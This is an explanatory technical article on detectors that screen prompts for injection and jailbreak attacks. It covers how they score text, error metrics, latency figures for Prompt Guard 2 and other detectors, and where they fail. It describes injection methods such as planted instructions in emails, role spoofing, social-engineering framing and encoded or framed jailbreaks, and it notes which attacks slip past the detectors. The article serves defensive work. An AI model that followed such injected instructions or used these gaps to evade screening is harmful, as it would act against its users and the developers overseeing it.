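# Limits of transformer-based prompt sanitizers: speed, generalization and new injection patterns

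## How prompt sanitizers work and how they are judged

A prompt sanitizer is a program that screens text before a large language model acts on it. It guards against prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Some sanitizers block the whole text if it looks suspicious, while others remove the suspicious part and pass on the rest. Many are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, but are usually much smaller than the model they protect.

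The need for sanitizers grew as developers connected language models to email, web pages, company documents and payment systems. Models connected this way read text from strangers and can also take actions. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. A sanitizer's two main weaknesses are that it adds delay, which matters when an application must respond at once, and that it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

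### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, and in one of them a colleague writes that Thursday's meeting should move to Friday. The assistant should report that request but not move the meeting, because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had typed the same sentence into the assistant, moving the meeting would have been right. Whether the sentence is an instruction or data depends only on where it came from.

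The model has no reliable record of that origin. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long string, and the model predicts what text should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. For decades attackers have typed commands in SQL, the database query language, into web forms, hoping the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never executes the contents. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they use everything they receive to predict the next word.

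Developers try to impose a boundary by marking each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training the model on an instruction hierarchy. In this hierarchy, the developer outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes how attackers now exploit the hierarchy by making low-ranking text pass for high-ranking text.

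Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used activation probes to measure which role a model assigns to each part of a text. These probes are small classifiers that read the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. To train them, the researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. In an open OpenAI model, style overrode the label, and the parts written like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability and as user text with only 2%. Attack success also rose with role confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) leak data, the success rate was 2% where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was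 highest.

Some researchers want to build the separation between instructions and data into the network. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vector that represents each data token, so that the same word enters the network differently as data and as an instruction. That requires changing and retraining the model, which most application developers cannot do. A sanitizer appeals to them because it works with whatever model they already use. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

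### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the user is often the victim.

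A jailbreak is a prompt that a user uses to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. NIST counts it among direct attacks, but its aim differs from that of an injection. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a jailbreak need not subvert any application's instructions, while an injection need not ask for anything the model would refuse. For example, an injected instruction to move a meeting breaks no safety rule.

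Usage of the term "prompt injection" still varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for instructions from a third party, which excludes direct injection, and the programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post that people confuse it with jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). The confusion also affects training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on a pool that combined prompt injections with plainly harmful requests. A detector can score well on such a pool partly by recognizing dangerous subjects, which doesn't help it catch an injection written as a polite email about a calendar.

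### From text to decision

A transformer sanitizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a list of numbers. Then, in a step called self-attention, the network computes a weight for every other token in the text for each token, and blends their numbers into its own according to those weights. It repeats this step over several layers. The word "forward" starts with the same numbers in "forward the invoice" and "looking forward to it", but ends with different ones because the surrounding words differ.

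A final layer turns the result into a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be an attack. The sanitizer acts when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Akinrele and Gowda chose theirs in the usual way. They scored a set of prompts held back from training, tried a range of thresholds, and fixed the one that gave the best results before testing. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A detector's published results therefore apply to one threshold, and another operator may need a different one.

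Sanitizers differ in how text that scores above the threshold is handled. A detector only decides whether the text contains an attack, and the application then blocks the whole text or lets it through. For the email assistant, blocking means the user never sees a summary of that message. A removing sanitizer works on smaller pieces of the text. The system in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) scores each sentence, drops those above the threshold and passes the rest to the agent in their original order. If an attacker works an instruction into a sentence that also holds information the user needs, the system must either keep both or drop both.

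### Keyword rules and transformers

The simplest sanitizers use hand-written patterns, not a neural network, to search for stock phrases such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Patterns are fast, and an operator can see exactly why one flagged a prompt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern-only version of an open-source sanitizer on 8,276 attack prompts from three outside benchmarks. The sanitizer caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked the words it searches for. David C warns developers against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways.

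Transformers should handle rephrasing better, because their scores draw on meaning and word order. Akinrele and Gowda compared three approaches on prompts similar to the training data. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (defined below) for attacks and harmless texts, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.60. One using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, scored 0.83, and a fine-tuned transformer scored 0.95.

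The order changed on a harder test, which paired real injections with harmless sentences chosen because they contained attack-like vocabulary. Word counting scored highest, at 0.81, probably partly because of incidental differences in vocabulary between the two collections that made up the test. When Akinrele and Gowda added explicit flags for typical attack phrases to the word counts, the score fell to 0.62, presumably because the harmless sentences triggered the flags. Flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack is called over-defense.

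### What context adds

Plenty of legitimate text contains instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice to simplify long sentences and use the active voice. A detector that looks for instructions will flag this advice, even though the user wants the assistant to follow it. The text alone is not enough to determine whether the instructions are legitimate.

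A context-aware sanitizer takes in more than the suspicious text. It may use the task the user set, the surrounding document or conversation, and the source of the text. In the email example, the colleague's request to move the meeting conflicts with a task of summarizing and fits a task of handling scheduling requests. Developers have several ways to put such information to use:

- Liu and colleagues compute an embedding of the user's request together with the whole document, then a second one with a single sentence left out. The difference between the two measures what that sentence contributes in context. A small classifier receives this difference along with the embedding of the sentence by itself.
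- Jia and colleagues take the attention weights inside the protected model, between each token of the incoming text and each token of the higher-ranking instruction. Their classifier sorts texts into three groups: those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that serve it, and those with none.
- *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to say whether a text contains an attack. The judge receives the task, the untrusted text and the model's response, along with a rule that instructions necessary for the task do not count as injection.

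There is good evidence that context helps, with some reservations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections, Liu and colleagues' system cut attack success from 59.6% to zero against fixed attacks, and from 52.5% to 8.0% against attacks that a program revised in response to the defense. The share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present fell from 65.8% to 57.6%. A widely used detector from the company Protect AI, which scores text without the user's task, lowered that share to 47.4%, and on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with longer tasks, the agent it protected completed none. But Liu and colleagues generated their training data from examples in AgentDojo, so that benchmark partly resembled what their system was trained on. On AgentDyn, their system also reduced task completion, by ten percentage points.

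A sanitizer may lack the context it needs, and an attacker can fake that context. OpenAI sees the strongest real attacks moving toward social engineering, which surrounds the instruction with a plausible story. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background, and recommends limiting what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

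### Measuring errors

A detector can miss an attack or flag harmless text, and each standard measure captures a different aspect of these errors.

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- **False-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays low if either is low.
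- **AUC** is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Recall and FPR each concern one kind of text, so they do not depend on how common attacks are. Precision does, and so does F1. Take an application that receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, and assume that 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 97.5% recall and a 1% FPR will catch 97 or 98 of the attacks. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then a real attack. The same detector looks superb on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts:

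| | Balanced test set | One day of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Attacks flagged | 975 | 97.5 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 0.97% |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At this recall, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original figure, for half of the flags to be real attacks. Few published studies test detectors at an FPR close to this, but Jacob and colleagues compared detectors at 0.1%, where their own caught 65.3% of attacks and a prominent earlier one caught 9.4%.

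A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low FPR, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. In the hard test by Akinrele and Gowda, the word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.92 but found only 23% of the attacks when its threshold was set for a 1% FPR. A commercial-style scanner built on the Protect AI detector found none at the same FPR.

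Small test sets make low false-positive rates (FPRs) hard to measure. The hard test contained 339 harmless texts, so a 1% FPR corresponds to about three false alarms. The test on familiar data had only 40, so a single false alarm amounts to 2.5%. Results at "1% FPR" therefore depend on the few highest-scoring harmless texts, and one odd sentence can change them considerably. An operator who needs a 0.01% FPR would have to test on tens of thousands of harmless texts, preferably from the application's own traffic.

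### Where the delay comes from

Latency is the delay a sanitizer adds before the application can respond. It has four main parts. Queueing is the wait for a free processor, which can grow sharply when many requests arrive together. Network time is the trip to the sanitizer and back if it runs on another machine. Tokenization splits the text into tokens and is usually quick. Inference is the time the model takes to compute a score. A developer who times only inference on an idle machine will underestimate the delay users experience.

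An average is also misleading because delays vary. Engineers therefore report the median, the time within which half of requests finish, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% finish. Suppose 94 of 100 checks take 20 milliseconds and the other six, slowed by a burst of traffic, take 400. The median is 20 milliseconds, the mean is about 43, and the 95th percentile is 400.

If the check must finish before the model starts, the user waits for all of it. An application can avoid some of the delay by running a detector alongside the model and holding back any answer or action until both are done. The user then waits only for the slower of the two, but the operator also pays for the model's work on texts that the detector rejects. A sanitizer that removes text cannot run alongside the model, because the model needs the cleaned text as its input. A judge that examines the model's response,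 like the one in *AgentWatcher*, must wait for that response. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that scores that depend on the response allow only monitoring or delayed intervention.

Delays add up in agents. An agent that reads a web page, opens a file and queries a calendar takes in new untrusted text each time, and each text must be checked before the next step. Twenty checks of 50 milliseconds add one second to a task, while twenty checks by a judge that takes two seconds add 40 seconds. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty checks exceeds the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

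Longer texts also take more computation, because self-attention relates every token to every other. A text of 500 tokens involves 250,000 pairs and a text of 5,000 tokens involves 25 million, so ten times the text takes a hundred times the attention work. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to length, so the effect is mild for short messages and severe for long web pages. This is one reason some detectors scan a long text window by window.

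Measurements on whole agents are still scarce. Liu and colleagues compared running times with and without eleven defenses. Their own defense added about 5% on average on AgentDyn, whereas DataFilter, which uses a fine-tuned language model to strip out instructions, made runs 3.2 times as long. With the Protect AI detector, runs on AgentDojo took 1.6 times as long on average and 2.8 times as long at the 90th percentile. These figures cover the whole run, not just the sanitizer, so they also reflect changes in how much work the agent does. One defense appeared to make the agent 30% faster. An added check can't do that by itself, so the agent must have been doing less, perhaps because the defense had removed text it would otherwise have worked on.

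### Delay and computing cost

Latency also differs from computing cost, which is the processor time, and therefore the money, that each check uses. Spreading one check over several processors shortens the wait without reducing the total processor time. Grouping many texts into a batch uses the hardware more efficiently, but texts that arrive early have to wait for the batch to fill.

The method of Liu and colleagues can require much more computation than an ordinary detector without taking much longer to run. To score a page of 50 sentences, it embeds each sentence alone, the full page once, and 50 copies of the page with one sentence missing from each. It therefore makes 51 passes over a long text, while an ordinary detector makes one. A graphics processor can handle many of those copies at once, so the running time may be only 5% longer and the user may hardly notice. An operator screening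 a million texts a day would still have to pay for the extra computation.

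## Prompt Guard 2: a small transformer classifier and the time it needs

Prompt Guard 2 is a free detector from Meta that labels a text benign or malicious. Researchers often compare new detectors with it, so it serves as the field's standard small model. Meta released it in 2025 in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

According to the detector's model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the larger version builds on mDeBERTa-base and the smaller on DeBERTa-xsmall, two networks that Microsoft had already trained on ordinary text. Meta trained them further on harmless web text, user prompts, public collections of injections and jailbreaks, injections it created itself, and attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. It also changed the tokenizer to resist attacks that disguise words.

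Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. The first version had a separate injection label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found that label too broad to be useful. By Meta's definition, Prompt Guard 2 should let through a colleague's email asking to move a meeting, even though the email could mislead an assistant.

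### Its place in LlamaFirewall

Meta leaves such cases to other parts of LlamaFirewall, the open-source system it uses in production to protect agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced the system in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). In Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, Prompt Guard 2 reads user messages and untrusted material such as web pages. AlignmentCheck, a prompted language model, reads the agent's reasoning and looks for departures from the user's goal. CodeShield checks the code an agent writes for security flaws, and developers can add their own patterns.

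Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* assigns typical override phrasing to Prompt Guard, whether it comes from a user or from text a third party planted in a document. Only AlignmentCheck covers injections that redirect the agent without such phrasing. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the full system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. But AlignmentCheck needs a general-purpose language model, so Prompt Guard 2's speed doesn't represent that of the full system.

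### The custom loss

During training, a loss function expresses each error as a number, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Prompt Guard 2 produces two raw outputs, *b* for benign and *m* for malicious. Its attack score is eᵐ ÷ (eᵇ + eᵐ), which depends only on the gap between them. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. This loss never quite reaches zero, so widening the gap still reduces it, even for harmless texts that the detector already classifies correctly. The network may widen the gap by memorizing peculiarities of those texts. It then relies on familiarity to identify harmless text and may give unfamiliar harmless text a higher attack score.

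Meta adds a penalty based on energy, which in its simplest form is −log(eᵇ + eᵐ). Suppose a harmless prompt gets *b* = 3 and *m* = −3. Its attack score is 0.0025 and its energy is about −3. Raising *b* to 10 would reduce the cross-entropy from 0.0025 to 0.000002, but it would also lower the energy to −10. Because Meta penalizes large negative energies on harmless prompts, the added penalty would outweigh the small reduction in cross-entropy.

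Meta credits this loss for a large improvement in recall. It tested the detectors on a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, built from datasets it had not used in training. At a 1% FPR on English text, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger second version caught 97.5%. AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, because the first version's weakness was that it gave a few harmless texts very high scores.

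The new loss probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because Meta also expanded the training data and narrowed its definition of an attack, and the model card has no result for the loss alone. Meta now tells developers to move to the second version. Many had apparently not done so by September 2026, when the download counter for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, stood at about 4.5 million.

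### What the smaller model gives up

Meta timed each detector on an A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, using 512 tokens of text.

| | Version 1, 86M | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |
| Recall at 1% FPR, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC, multilingual | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
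| AgentDojo attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

The smaller model is almost five times as fast, but it misses 11.3% of the English attacks, compared with 2.5% for the larger model. The difference is much smaller on AgentDojo, where both models did far better than the Protect AI detector. That detector prevented 22.2% of attacks with the same reduction in the agent's utility. These results come from Meta's own tests. Detection is much lower on some outside datasets, and Mozilla.ai reports an F1 of only 0.24 on one of them in *Prompt Guard*.

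The smaller model falls furthest behind the larger one on non-English text, where it ranks an attack below a harmless text 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the larger model. Meta attributes this to the base model, DeBERTa-xsmall, which has no version with multilingual pretraining. The model card doesn't give multilingual recall at a 1% false positive rate, so it is unclear how many more attacks the smaller model misses. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests the smaller model for developers with limited hardware who handle only English. An operator can also use both models in a cascade.

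### Scanning a long document

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at once, or roughly 380 English words. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. A document of 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, needs 98 segments. On an A100, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds per segment, or about 9.1 seconds to scan all 98 one after another. The smaller model takes 1.9 seconds.

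These times would be far longer without splitting, because self-attention would involve 2.5 billion pairs of tokens instead of about 26 million. A detector can also stop as soon as it flags a window, but this rarely saves time, because most documents are harmless and it has to scan those to the end.

Processing windows in batches reduces the total time. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a code library, gives a default limit of 16 windows per batch, so 98 windows need seven batches. If a full batch took no longer than a single window, the larger model would finish in 0.65 seconds and the smaller one in 0.14 seconds.

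The time saved depends on how much of the processor a single window leaves idle. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a detector that checks a model's answer token by token. On an H100, the GPU generation after the A100, processing 64 answers at once instead of one lengthened each step by only 6.7%, because the processor had spent most of its time starting operations rather than computing. A 512-token window gives the processor much more work than a single token, so it probably leaves less of the processor idle.

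*Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports a smaller gain from batching. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, ran on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. One prompt of up to 256 tokens took 387 milliseconds and a batch of eight took 1,842, which is 41% less time per prompt. A batch of 32 did not fit in memory. Batching probably speeds up Prompt Guard 2 more than Llama Guard 3, because Prompt Guard 2 is about a hundredth of the size, but less than it speeds up HaloGuard.

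Seven A100s processing 14 windows each would finish in about 1.3 seconds with the larger model, but total GPU time would not fall. Without savings from batching, an operator screening 100,000 such documents a day would need ten to eleven A100s running constantly for the larger model and a little over two for the smaller.

### What splitting loses

An instruction that crosses a boundary may look harmless in both halves. The usual remedy is to let neighboring windows overlap, so that any passage no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one of them. F5's *Prompt Guard*, documentation for an experimental component that runs the detector in a network gateway, sets a default overlap of half a window. *SusFactor*, another detector, uses only 50 tokens. Applied to the 50,000-token document with Meta's timings, these settings give:

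| Overlap | Windows | 86M model | 22M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 9.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 50 tokens | 109 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s |
| 256 tokens | 195 | 18.0 s | 3.8 s |

Overlap does not help when the evidence lies far apart. *GuardNet* (2026) points out that a detector limited to 512 tokens can miss an attack that the protected model, with its much longer window, processes as a whole. The detector can also raise a false alarm when a security manual quotes an attack and explains it two pages later, because it scores the quotation without the explanation.

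Splitting also produces more false alarms. DragonHPC takes the highest window score as the score of the whole text, so one mistaken window can flag a whole document. If each of 98 harmless windows had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.99⁹⁸, or 63%, of harmless documents would be flagged. Windows from one document resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower. Still, if windows were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of documents would require an FPR of about 0.01% per window, and Meta's recall figures are for an FPR of 1%.

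### JavelinGuard: longer windows and larger networks

A detector with a longer window needs fewer splits. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, built five types of detector on newer networks of the same general kind as DeBERTa. Most of their models use ModernBERT-large, which has 395 million parameters and reads 8,192 tokens at once, so the 50,000-token document would fit in seven windows. The types differ in how they turn the network's output into a decision:

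- **Sharanga** averages the numbers for all tokens and applies one simple layer.
- **Mahendra** learns how much weight each token deserves and uses a deeper classifier.
- **Raudra** extends Mahendra with separate token weights and classifiers for jailbreaks and injections.
- **Vaishnava** passes the network's summary of the text to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote.
- **Ashwina** uses XGBoost instead, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

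Datta and Rajasekar timed these against Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model they used as an LLM judge. The first column of figures shows averages across five outside test sets. The other columns come from JavelinBench, their own collection of difficult cases.

| Detector | Latency, five sets | Latency, JavelinBench | Recall, JavelinBench | FPR, JavelinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
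| Sharanga | 24.1 ms | 37.7 ms | 83.8% | 9.1% |
| Mahendra | 25.2 ms | 38.5 ms | 91.7% | 4.4% |
| Raudra | 23.9 ms | 38.5 ms | 91.3% | 1.9% |
| Vaishnava | 100.5 ms | 36.8 ms | 72.6% | 5.7% |
| Ashwina | 25.1 ms | 16.2 ms | 72.2% | 2.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 16.1 ms | 21.9 ms | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 16.0 ms | 18.4 ms | 57.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,022 ms | 801 ms | 70.0% | 0.4% |

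Raudra looks like the best choice here, since it catches far more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 and takes 8 to 20 milliseconds longer. But the team that trained it also decided what counts as an attack in JavelinBench, and the detectors ran at different false positive rates. Datta and Rajasekar also kept GPT-4o's instructions short to save time, so it might have done better with a more careful prompt.

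The small differences in latency are not reliable. Ashwina runs the same network as Sharanga and then adds a second classifier, so it can't really be twice as fast. The two versions of Prompt Guard with 86 million parameters should take equally long, as they did in Meta's test, but on JavelinBench the first took 38 milliseconds and the second 22. Datta and Rajasekar name the GPUs they used for training but not the machine used for timing. Their table still supports the broader result that a small classifier runs tens of times faster than a judge.

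The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 took the same time, which is more surprising because Meta found a nearly fivefold difference. Prompt length probably explains most of this discrepancy. Both networks have twelve layers, and on a short prompt a GPU spends much of its time starting each layer's operations, however large the layer is. The smaller model becomes faster when there is enough text to keep the GPU busy, as in full windows or large batches. A chat application that checks one short message at a time may lose recall by using the smaller model and gain almost no speed.

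### Other hardware and heavy traffic

Later measurements support this explanation. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports 9.2 to 9.5 milliseconds per prompt for Prompt Guard 2 on an H100, with almost no difference between its two sizes. *Semalith v1.4* reports 11.6 milliseconds for up to 256 tokens on an RTX 4090, using a network with about as many layers and parameters as the larger Prompt Guard 2. That network ran with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster than the 32-bit numbers Meta uses to distribute Prompt Guard 2.

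Meta's 92.4 milliseconds may therefore overstate the time a well-tuned system needs. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Prompt Guard and a second detector, LLM Guard, each handled 35 to 39 queries a second at 512 tokens. At that rate, the 98 windows would take between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds, which is still too slow for an application that must respond immediately.

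Model size affects speed more on ordinary processors. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for small harmful-content classifiers on a six-core AMD desktop chip. The median time was 7.6 milliseconds for a network with 22 million parameters and 24.5 milliseconds for one with 66 million. Restricting the networks to two virtual cores, to imitate a small rented server, raised the medians only to 8.3 and 28.0 milliseconds. Prompt Guard 2 would probably be slower on the same chip, because its networks have twice as many layers.

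The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which is simpler and not a transformer, is faster still. It scanned 2,000 words in under 10 milliseconds on average, on a 16-core Apple laptop with no GPU. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would need about six windows for the same text and take roughly half a second on an A100. The simpler detector computes an embedding for each short stretch of text and applies a single linear rule, but it was designed for one family of injections.

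All these tests timed a detector on a machine with no other traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested small safety classifiers under load, using Nvidia's TensorRT software. The fastest handled 193.6 requests a second, or one every 5.2 milliseconds, but its median latency was 480 milliseconds and its 99th-percentile latency was 900. At those rates about 90 requests were in progress at any moment, so most of the delay was probably queueing. To shorten the waits, an operator would have to send each machine less traffic and pay for more machines.

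*Persona Guardrail* (2026) shows that careful serving can keep delays down. Its detector is a language model that produces a single token, allow or block, and its designers wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 queries a second, the median time rose only from 19 to 25 milliseconds, the 90th percentile stayed near 60, and the 99th rose from 77 to 104. The designers also kept oversized inputs from delaying other requests, since one long document split into 98 windows could otherwise hold up dozens of short messages.

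## Embedding filters: scoring a prompt by similarity of meaning

Meta had to train a whole network to build Prompt Guard 2, and it has to retrain it when attacks change. An embedding filter avoids most of that work by using a network already trained to represent meaning. It computes a semantic score from the network's output without changing the network's parameters. The score estimates, from a text's meaning rather than its keywords, how likely the text is to be an attack.

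### From a prompt to a score

The filter first passes the prompt through an embedding model, usually a small transformer. The model produces a list of numbers for each token and typically averages these lists into one, called the embedding. "Cancel my order" and "I no longer want what I bought" share no words, but their embeddings should be close because they have similar meanings.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

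cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the filter has stored one known attack as (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

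| New text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the stored attack |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack in other words | (4, 3, 0) | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| A teacher's question about how such attacks work | (4, 4, 2) | 28 ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.93 |
| A cake recipe | (3, 0, 4) | 9 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the filter catches the reworded attack and passes the recipe, but it also flags the teacher.

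A filter can also feed the embedding to a light classifier instead of comparing it with stored attacks. The simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant to get z. It then converts z to the probability that the prompt is an attack, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A z of 3 gives 0.95 and a z of −3 gives 0.05. With stored attacks, an operator can add a new example in moments and see which one triggered a match. A classifier needs retraining to learn a new attack, but it also learns from harmless texts, so it can give little weight to features that they share with attacks.

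### Sentra-Guard: a store combined with a transformer

Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, use both approaches. Their system translates each prompt into English and then runs three checks in parallel:

- A search finds the most similar prompts in a store of known harmful and known safe examples.
- A fine-tuned transformer estimates the probability that the prompt is an attack.
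- A general language model, with no training on attacks, judges whether the label "harmful" or "safe" follows from the prompt.

The system combines the three scores and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirms an attack, the system adds it to the store so that similar prompts can match it later.

Hasan and colleagues report that Sentra-Guard caught 24,144 of 24,145 harmful prompts, with an average latency of 47 milliseconds on a T4, an older Nvidia GPU. It also flagged seven harmless prompts, all containing scientific or technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", an instrument that measures the heat of combustion.

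These figures are hard to accept as they stand. Hasan and colleagues held out 15% of the main dataset's roughly 28,000 prompts for testing, or about 4,200. A test with 24,145 attacks must have included many prompts from outside the held-out set, possibly some that the system had trained on or stored. Matching a prompt to a stored copy doesn't show how the system handles new attacks. A separate test across five languages gave more believable results, with detection between 94.3% and 99.5% and an FPR between 0.6% and 2.1%.

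The 47-millisecond latency is also doubtful. Hasan and colleagues timed the general language model alone at 385 milliseconds, and parallel checks take at least as long as the slowest one. Either the full system often skips that model or the two timings used different conditions. The 47 milliseconds also can't include human review. Sentra-Guard cuts every prompt to 64 tokens, about 50 English words, so its transformer would never receive an instruction in the third paragraph of an email.

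### Reflex-Guard: compact embeddings and seven classifiers

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simpler filter. The filter first checks the prompt for known types of disguise and decodes any encoded text it finds. An embedding model with 33 million parameters then turns the prompt into 384 numbers, from which a classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

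Ahmed and colleagues compared seven classifiers, and an operator would choose one of them. K-nearest neighbors classifies a prompt by a vote among the five most similar training prompts, so it works much like a store. One of the others is logistic regression, and the remaining five each combine many decision trees. The delays in this table are for the whole filter and were measured on a T4 with 100 prompts.

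| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Mean delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 53 ms | 326 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 95.1% | 55 ms | 285 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 70 ms | 464 ms |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 94.0% | 86 ms | 541 ms |
| K-nearest neighbors | 86.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms | 492 ms |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 92.8% | 117 ms | 355 ms |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 93.0% | 194 ms | 423 ms |

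The headline claim of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds combines HistGradientBoosting's recall with LightGBM's latency, which excludes overheads such as data conversion.

The dataset has 30,568 prompts. All 13,000 harmful training prompts came from one collection, written by people trying to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models, and all the harmless ones came from another, AlpacaEval. A classifier can therefore do well partly by learning how the two collections differ in style. The harmful prompts are mostly direct requests for dangerous content, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test indirect injection.

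The HistGradientBoosting version was also tested on three kinds of disguised jailbreak. It caught all 60 attacks that append machine-generated noise to a harmful request. It caught all 100 encoded attacks with the decoding step on, but only 7% of them with it off. It caught none of the 60 attacks that place a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame, because they scored only 0.05 on average.

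Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 attacks, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. But at the much higher threshold of 0.25, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2%, so about one flag in twenty was a false alarm. Lowering the threshold can't remove false alarms, so the two results conflict, and the false alarm rate at 0.03 is unknown.

### The argument for staying under 100 milliseconds

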